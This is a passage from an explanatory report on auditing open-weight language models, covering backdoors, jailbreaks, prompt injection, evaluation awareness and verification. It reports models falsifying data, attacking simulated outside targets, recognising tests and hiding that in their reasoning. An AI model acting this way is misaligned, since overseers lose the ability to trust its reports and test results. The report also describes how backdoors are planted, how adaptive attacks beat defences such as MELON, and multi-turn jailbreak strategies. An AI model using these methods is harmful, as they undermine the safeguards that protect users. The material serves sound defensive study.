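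An attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning would not leave such an obvious mark, but the change may still reveal the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how much fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's response to each. It also tested three attackers who tried to hide the change deeper in the network. The basic method, which represents each token in isolation, still recovered the trigger in eight of 12 cases and ranked it between 8th and 930th in the other four. A revised version, which represents each token as it appears in context, recovered the trigger in all 12. These are good results, but 12 cases are few and the triggers were fixed phrases.

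Comparison requires a clean original. In the bank's case, the intruder tampered with the developer's own training run, so no clean version of the finished model exists. Comparison is much more useful when someone alters a model after its developer has released it, and it then depends on the signatures and ancestry tests described earlier.

#### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and others try to discover it without being told what it is. In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which four teams investigated a model the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only send prompts did not. An outside assessor of an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data, which is more access than the fourth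 team had but less than the other three. A hidden objective may be easier to find than a backdoor, because it can influence many ordinary answers.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, used a more automated version of the same idea in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. Detectors had to sort collections of models into clean and backdoored ones. Both kinds of exercise are fairer than tests in which a tool's developers also plant the backdoors, but the results still apply only to the kinds of behaviour planted.

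### What the 2026 demonstrations tested

In 2026 several security companies planted backdoors in popular open-weight models. In their reports, they often conclude that such backdoors are very hard to detect. The strength of their evidence depends on which detection methods they tried.

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment at the security company AISLE with five models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion weights. Each model learned to repair security flaws correctly, but also to add an extra line whenever the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line was harmless and only printed "Hacked". Training took from 14 minutes to a few hours per model and cost about $30.

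Mada then gave each model 941 repair tasks. The line appeared in all 613 repairs to the kernel, including 463 to files that Mada had kept out of the training data. It appeared in none of the 328 other repairs, some of which involved similar code from other operating systems. The repairs themselves were always correct.

These tests show how precisely a model can learn a trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase. They don't show whether detectors would fail, because Mada examined only the models' outputs and reports no results from a backdoor scanner, probe or comparison of weights. Mada recommends testing a model in the settings that an attacker would most want to target. For example, a team that works on the Linux kernel would activate this backdoor the first time it tested the model on its own files, while a team that writes web pages might never do so. But the kernel team would also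 have to notice the change, and a real attacker would insert a subtle flaw instead of the word "Hacked".

The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. Help Net Security reports that the model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared during work in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. This is plausible for the malware scanners and accuracy tests that most companies use, but Help Net Security reports no results for specialised backdoor detectors.

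Some recent models contain large memory tables, from which they look up stored values for short sequences of tokens. A gate controls how much each value influences the rest of the model. In *BadEngram* (2026), researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing only this memory. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and went off by mistake on 0.1% of similar inputs without it. Restoring the original memory values or closing the gates cut the success rate to 0.32% or less, which confirmed that the backdoor was in the memory.

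In the controlled experiment, the changes affected about 0.02% of the model's weights. An assessor who compared or scanned only the main network would find it unaltered. Comparing every file's hash with the publisher's would reveal the changes.

In a similar demonstration, Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security company Semgrep used only ten poisoned examples to make a model write code that would let attackers run their own commands, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour.

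MetaBackdoor is an attack triggered by the length of the input. Its developers tested three existing defences against it, and according to Help Net Security, all three either failed or caught the attack by accident. The defences looked for unusual text, but a long input made of ordinary sentences contains none.

### False alarms and adaptive attackers

A platform that scanned thousands of models for backdoors would face the same problem with false alarms as one that scans for malicious code. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. With these rates, which are made up for illustration, the scanner would flag 9 models with backdoors and about 100 clean ones.

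| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean models | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All models | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is therefore 9 in 109, or about 8%. A pass reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. If the false positive rate were 21%, the highest value compatible with Microsoft's results on 13 clean models, the platform would get about 2,100 false alarms.

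Running a second scanner on the flagged models would remove most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first scanner's. With the same error rates, it would again flag about eight of the nine backdoored models and only one of the hundred clean ones. But two scanners that both look for memorised phrases will probably miss the same backdoors and may raise the same false alarms.

Someone has to investigate each remaining alarm, and the answer may stay unclear. In October 2026 the AI developer Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a security test. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* quotes Cohere's co-founder as saying that it is hard to assign an intention to such behaviour. Other researchers thought the model had probably learned during training exercises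 to store files on Alibaba's servers. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour and not measured how often it occurred unprompted. The weights were available and the behaviour was on record, but people still could not agree on whether anybody had planted it.

The calculation in the table assumes that the scanner's detection rate is the same for every backdoor. This may be reasonable for attackers who don't know about the scanner, but those who do can test their models against it before releasing them. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 models that had the same trigger and planted response. If those misses were random, an attacker using existing methods would need about eight attempts on average to get a model past it. The scanner would detect almost none of the models released by attackers who test them this way.

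Attackers can also redesign the backdoor to remove the signal that a detector uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so that approximate matches would no longer reveal it. Two attacks on image classifiers show how large the effect of a redesign can be:

- HAMLOCK, described in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026), splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. The model only produces a signal when it sees the trigger, and a hidden circuit then changes the answer. Several detectors caught the same trigger almost every time when the researchers planted it in the usual way. Against the split version, two scanners found nothing and other tools did little better than guessing.
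- BadBone, described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), becomes active only after the victim adapts the model to a task. The researchers tried six published defences on it. Two of these, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. Once adapted, the models responded to the trigger nearly 99% of the time.

The methods that failed here were mostly developed for image models, so the results don't prove that scanners for language models would also fail. Defenders can also adapt to redesigned backdoors, as they did with the method that recovered all 12 triggers from fine-tuned weights. But an attacker only has to defeat the detectors that exist when the model is released, and the theoretical work mentioned earlier suggests that some backdoors may escape every efficient detector.

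### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator who can't be sure of finding a backdoor can retrain the model to try to remove it, but ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable. MetaBackdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial training on an unrelated task. More specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions one that trains the model to resist harmful changes to its activations. In the models tested, this improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

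*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies another method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also disables the unknown backdoor. The study used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, as an agent that could manage files, send email and make bank payments. The original backdoors responded to a location, a network address, a language or a formal writing style, and made the agent take actions such as deleting files or transferring money.

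Simply planting the second backdoor often destroyed the original. Across 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues report that this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The original survived fully in 15 experiments and partly in 10. In another 19, its trigger still worked but now set off the second backdoor's action. These counts would leave more than 56% erased, so the figure is approximate.

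Training the model to ignore the second trigger removed most of the survivors. In 40 tests of this stage, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35. The result depended somewhat on the training method:

| What the model learned to do when it saw the second trigger | Original backdoor's success rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the user's task without mentioning the trigger | 21 of 22 tests |
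| Acknowledge the trigger, refuse the planted action and carry on | 14 of 18 tests |

The first method reduced the model's success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. This is a modest drop, although the unmodified model completed only 50 to 69% of the tasks.

The original backdoor never survived unchanged when the two triggers were of the same type, for example two locations. The model may use one mechanism to recognise all triggers of a type, so that the second backdoor overwrites the link between recognition and action. Overwriting may have been easier in this experiment than it would be in a real attack, because Huang and colleagues trained each model to announce that it had recognised a trigger, using the same sentence for every trigger of that type. An attacker would have no reason to include such a sentence.

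Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. The subsequent training again helped, reducing the success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also gave the defender one of the original triggers. Training the model to ignore it disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors, so a defender who has found one backdoor can't assume that the rest are gone.

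When given the original trigger, one treated model completed the user's task normally, but activations in its middle layers still showed traces of having recognised the trigger. These traces might make it easier for later fine-tuning to bring the backdoor behaviour back.

All these results come from one model in one test environment, and the original backdoors had no special protection against removal. Huang and colleagues cite other work on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning. Like rounding, retraining invalidates the publisher's signature, and the operator has to retest the altered model.

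The most serious difficulty is checking whether the treatment worked. Huang and colleagues could measure each original backdoor's success rate because they had planted it and knew its trigger. The bank doesn't know the intruder's trigger, or even whether there is one. If the treated model behaved normally on every test, that wouldn't show the treatment had worked, because the model behaved normally before it too.

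## Testing how a model behaves under attack

An assessor who can only send inputs to a model can still attack it and observe how it responds. This is the main way to find out whether hostile inputs can subvert a model, including one that nobody has tampered with. The same tests can also set off a backdoor, but only if one of the inputs happens to contain its trigger.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

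In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its designer wanted to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, somebody else tries to make the model act against the user's wishes, usually by hiding instructions in a document, web page or email that the model reads.

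Both attacks are possible because a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and any outside text as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model which parts to obey, but nothing enforces this. One successful injection from the study was a short note claiming that company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain file. A model asked only to move a meeting would then also delete the file.

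If the bank in the earlier example lets a model read customers' emails, prompt injection is probably a greater danger than jailbreaking, because anyone who can email the bank can attempt an injection, while a jailbreak requires a user who wants the model to misbehave.

### How a test produces a success rate

A tester chooses a set of attacks, sends them to the model and has a judge decide which ones worked. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. It depends heavily on the judge, on how many attempts the attacker gets and on how much effort goes into each attack.

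**The judge.** A simple program can check whether an attack made the model print a fixed phrase. Deciding whether a long answer would help a criminal is harder, and testers usually use another language model to judge this. The choice of judge can change the result noticeably, as it did in Ding's experiment with paired adapters. Attackers can also fool automated judges, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

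If a judge recognises a share *s* of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share *f* of failed ones as successes, a true success rate *p* produces a measured rate of

*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

If *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, a true rate of 60% would appear as 56%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 5% would appear as 9.25%, nearly twice as high. Judging errors therefore matter most for well-defended models.

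An attacker can usually try more than once, so an attack that rarely works can still succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, this is 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the company's flagship model, reports results for both single and repeated attempts. In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attempts. In a separate test with 1,810 attacks, the security company Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But even at the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's tests, an attacker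 who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Static tests take the least time and computing power. They use a fixed list of attacks, often published ones, which the model's developer may have trained it to resist. Adaptive attacks take more time and computing power because the attacker, who knows about the defence, keeps changing the attack until it works.

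### Single prompts and longer conversations

A test that stops after one prompt can make a model look much safer than it is in conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the technology company Cisco. They sent inputs and read outputs, without knowing in advance what protections, if any, were in place.

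In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 hostile prompts with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, another language model played the attacker for an average of five to ten turns, adjusting its approach to the tested model's answers. It pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies: starting with innocent questions and slowly escalating, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, using role play, wording the request ambiguously, and rephrasing a request after a refusal.

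| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% |

For every model, attacks succeeded more often in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn tests, by a factor of 1.7 to 8.5. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b had the same single-turn rate, but their multi-turn rates differed by more than 14 percentage points, so a model's single-turn result is a poor guide to its multi-turn result.

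The study doesn't show how much of the increase comes from conversation itself, because the two tests used different requests and the multi-turn attacker had several chances to get an answer. A fairer comparison would use the same goals in both tests and give the single-turn attacker five to ten separate attempts at each.

The precision of the multi-turn figures is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report a total of 499 conversations "across all models". If they divided these evenly, each model had about 62, and the margin of error for a measured rate of 50% would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points. If each model had 499, the margin would be about four points. In either case, chance could easily explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, but not the one between Mistral and Gemma.

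GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, served as both attacker and judge in the multi-turn test, and a stronger attacker might have succeeded more often. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have made errors in both directions and that repeating the tests might give different results. They attribute the differences between models partly to how much each developer prioritised safety, but eight models are too few to establish this. Gemma, which had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate, has only one billion weights, so it may have been less capable of producing the harmful material. Cisco sells products for testing and protecting models, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.

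### What happens when attackers adapt

Developers have published many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, often reporting that attacks almost never succeed. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. Their automated methods repeatedly try attacks, score the model's responses and use the scores to write better attacks. One method has a language model rewrite the most promising attacks, and another uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences.

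| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt that a program has optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
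| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to block suspicious text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to block suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
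| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a detector model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

The defences had looked much stronger in static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. In AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for models that use software tools, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. These low rates don't show whether the defences can stop attacks that aren't on the list.

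The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the model normally, then runs it again with an instruction to summarise the material it has read. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material and not from the user. An attacker who knew this added a note telling any system summarising the text to ignore the hidden instructions. The model then didn't repeat the action in the second run, so MELON raised no alarm.

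These rates are for determined attackers with plenty of computing power. When attacking the classifiers, the program also had access to their ratings of how suspicious each attempt was, which a real attacker might not have. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

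People did even better than the automated attacks. In a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69% and the competitors, taken together, in 100%. A single expert might not succeed in all of them. An assessor who relies only on automated tools would miss some attacks that people can find.

### Tests of the most advanced models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the protections of leading models before and after release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request.

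AISI's attacks always succeeded eventually, so the time they took is a better measure of a model's security than whether they succeeded. AISI compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known jailbreak to the first, but more than seven hours to develop a new one for the second. Both tests concerned biological weapons, which developers guard against especially carefully.

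Other requests may be much easier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The time also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models. Davies points out that a model can therefore look very robust in its developer's published tests while users may still get harmful answers on other subjects soon after release.

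More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, meaning the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone with the weights can easily remove a model's refusals or switch off the filters around it. This makes misuse much harder to prevent, but it matters less to a bank that runs its own copy, because altering another copy does not change the bank's. However, an attacker can use the public weights to develop attacks in private and then try them on the bank's copy.

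Results from 2026 suggest that seven hours of expert work is not a lasting barrier. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

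According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI combined conventional software flaws with an attack on the model, and its demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing the model alone would have missed the software flaws, which is a reason to test whole applications too.

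### What a test without failures can establish

If a model passes all *n* independent tests, the formula given earlier implies, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 10,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, so a service that receives a million similar requests could have up to about 300 failures.

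Two common problems weaken the true bound. First, test prompts are often variations on a few templates. If a tester produces 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic attacks, the results may be so closely related that they provide little more information than 100 independent tests would. The bound would then be nearer to 3% than 0.03%. Second, the judge may miss failures. If it recognises only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to about 3/(*s* · *n*).

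The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. In a test described in OpenAI's system card, the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Somebody who tested only the second prompt would correctly calculate a bound of 3/20,000, or 0.015%, but the rate measured with the first prompt was more than 11 times as high.

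#### The chance of finding a secret trigger

A backdoor is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so a tester who tried 10,000 at random would have a one in 100 billion chance of finding the trigger.

A trigger is much easier to find if approximate versions of it also work, as fragments often did in the tests of Microsoft's scanner. The table shows how long a complete search would take at ten tests per second.

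| What activates the backdoor | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One particular token | 10^5 | Under 3 hours |
| Two particular tokens in order | 10^10 | About 32 years |
| Three particular tokens in order | 10^15 | About 3 million years |

Trying every single token would therefore be sensible, and anyone who can send a model inputs can do it. The tester still has to recognise the planted behaviour when it appears, and an attacker can train a model to ignore incomplete triggers. Searching the weights can narrow the candidates, but it requires white-box access.

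### Booz Allen's trials of coding models

A tester can narrow the search by guessing which situations an attacker would care about. The US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton did this in May 2026 to test whether AI models write less secure code for the US government. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials in which four Chinese models and one American model wrote about 460,000 lines of code in total.

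In one test, Booz Allen asked each model to build an administration system, either with no mention of a customer or for a US government agency, and compared the flaws in the code. It also asked the models to help US agencies with tasks on subjects that are politically sensitive in China and recorded how often they refused. The refusal rates here come from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

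| Model | Change in vulnerability score for the US government | Refusals of politically sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (American) | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that any model introduced flaws intentionally. But the headline of its press release is less careful, saying that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code". This suggests that the flaws were hidden deliberately. The report's evidence is that the code looked secure and standard scanners missed the flaws, but the same is true of many accidental flaws.

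#### How strong the evidence is

In a technical appendix, Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs but says that refusals left only 1,016 to score for vulnerabilities. Five models, eight tasks, 27 descriptions of the customer and two languages make 2,160 combinations, so fewer than half could have had even one scored run. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, which helps, but it also notes that the same model and prompt can produce a refusal in one run and poor code in the next.

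The published charts have no error bars, so readers can't tell whether changes of 5%, 18% or 20% are more than chance. An increase of 130% is harder to attribute to chance, although a few bad runs could produce it if the original score was low. The missing runs might also bias the comparison. If a model refused more often when the customer was the US government, the remaining runs may not be comparable with those for a neutral customer.

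As controls, some prompts in the trials named a restaurant, a football club or the Chinese government as the customer. But the charts of code quality compare only the prompt for a US agency with the one that names no customer. If Qwen also wrote worse code for a football club, the cause would be the extra words in the prompt. If it wrote worse code for every government, the cause might be that government systems need more features, each of which can contain flaws. That explanation would be less likely if the score measures flaws per line of code, as the appendix's term "vulnerability density" suggests.

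For some experiments, Booz Allen replaced the short description of the customer with longer ones that differed in more than nationality. The neutral one only told the model that it was a senior software engineer. The American one also told it to meet strict security standards and take pride in secure code. Any difference in the resulting code could come from those security instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of working for the United States. An increase in flaws would still be surprising, because the instructions should have made the code safer.

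The refusal test had a better control. Most of the requests about China had a version about Russia, such as a tool to detect Russian hackers instead of Chinese ones. A model that refused only the version about China was probably reacting to that subject and not to the US government. But according to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the version about China "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with average refusal rates of 8 to 80%. Two of the 11 requests about China have no Russian counterpart in the published list, including one for a messaging app for Uyghurs abroad.

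#### Possible causes other than sabotage

Training a model to avoid certain subjects could unintentionally make its code worse. Booz Allen describes a run in which MiniMax M2.5 had to write missile-defence software. In its written reasoning, the model cited a rule against helping the military, then wrote the code anyway. The code had more flaws than usual and tried to use six software components that didn't exist. The model's training to refuse military work may have conflicted with its training to complete the user's task. One run can't establish that training caused the flaws, but the appendix also cites research by the security company CrowdStrike in which certain words in a prompt lowered the average quality of a model's code.

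Deliberate sabotage would be more plausible if the same exploitable flaw appeared repeatedly for the targeted customer and almost never for others. The backdoors that Mada planted at AISLE followed this pattern, altering every repair to the Linux kernel and no other repairs. Booz Allen reports only a change in the average. But a careful attacker could plant a weak, irregular tendency to write bad code, so the lack of a consistent pattern doesn't rule out sabotage.

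Operators can learn from the trials without settling the question of intent, because code with more flaws is a problem whatever the cause. Booz Allen also points out that running each prompt only once in an acceptance test shows just one of the many answers a model might give. The company proposes blocking Chinese models from US government work, and Help Net Security notes that it sells AI evaluation and government technology services. According to Fox News, the four Chinese developers did not respond to requests for comment.

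### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. It may not if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure this ability by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer and counting how often it mentions being in a test.

By this measure, evaluation awareness is now common. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's responses, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, and concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

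Tests built from real work can be harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to its models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Voiced suspicion of a test therefore doesn't seem to explain why Astra behaved better.

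But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in that reasoning. The measured rates may therefore be too low, and excluding the cases in which a model mentioned a test may not remove every case in which it recognised one.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the model seemed to have accidental internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code into somebody else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If it attacked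 only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, it might behave better on a real network. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated and then attacked them.

Making a test look real is hard. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was testing it. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

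An attacker could exploit this by training a model to hide its planted behaviour whenever an input resembles a test. Public benchmarks would be especially easy to recognise, because the attacker can include them in the training. A bank could make its tests harder to recognise by keeping the questions private and basing them on its own past work, as OpenAI did with its employees' tasks.

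## What can be proved about a model, and what cannot

Unlike a test, a proof can cover a whole set of inputs, so it could in principle rule out a backdoor whose trigger the bank doesn't know. Researchers can already prove some properties of neural networks, but mostly for networks much smaller than today's language models and for properties much simpler than security. Cryptographers have proved that there are backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

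### What a guarantee looks like

The standard mathematical guarantee about a neural network is that every input in one defined set produces an output in another defined set. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all the images that can be made by changing each colour value in a particular photograph by at most 1%, and the permitted outputs might be those in which "stop sign" gets the highest score. Such a guarantee applies only to that photograph.

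Most verification tools work by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with one input *x*, two internal units and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose *x* can be any number from −1 to 1, and the claim to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it includes cases where both units are large at once, which can't happen. The tool therefore splits the range in two. If *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so the claim is true.

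For networks built from units like these, a tool that keeps splitting will eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, which is called exact verification. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2^300 cases. In practice, tools try to calculate bounds tight enough to avoid most of the splitting.

Randomised smoothing is a different method that treats the model as a black box. The operator adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if a share *p* of the noisy copies gets the winning answer, that answer can't change unless the input moves by at least

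radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose that 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same answer. By the formula given earlier for tests without a failure, *p* is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75. With σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.69. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by nearly 0.69, or 10,000 values by nearly 0.0069 each, without changing the answer.

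This guarantee covers the majority vote, not a single run of the model. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the operator estimates *p* from a sample.

### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The table shows some of the networks.

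| Task | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | For set ranges of five measurements, the advice meets a stated condition |
| Image classification with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
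| Image classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | Limited changes, to anything from one pixel to the whole image, don't change the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because the competing teams voted on which problems to include and the winners had proposed several of them. The winning team also made the small transformers in the table unusually shallow and narrow, because transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify.

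Training a network so that tools can verify it tends to make it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained for this purpose, labelled 83.5% of the unaltered test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the classifier would still give the correct label if each colour value changed by up to 2/255. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such classifiers and 60,000 images, the tool had no answer for 2,994 after 1,000 seconds each.

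The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. In the long run, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

#### Attempts with language

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how narrow a guarantee about text can be. One classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate paraphrases, draw a box around the resulting points and use the tool to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers, and it doesn't apply to paraphrases whose points fall outside the box.

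*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input shift very slightly. Its certificates are good evidence but not strict proofs, because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. In a test of 50 samples with one size of shift, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates but lowered the share of samples certified from 54% to 40%.

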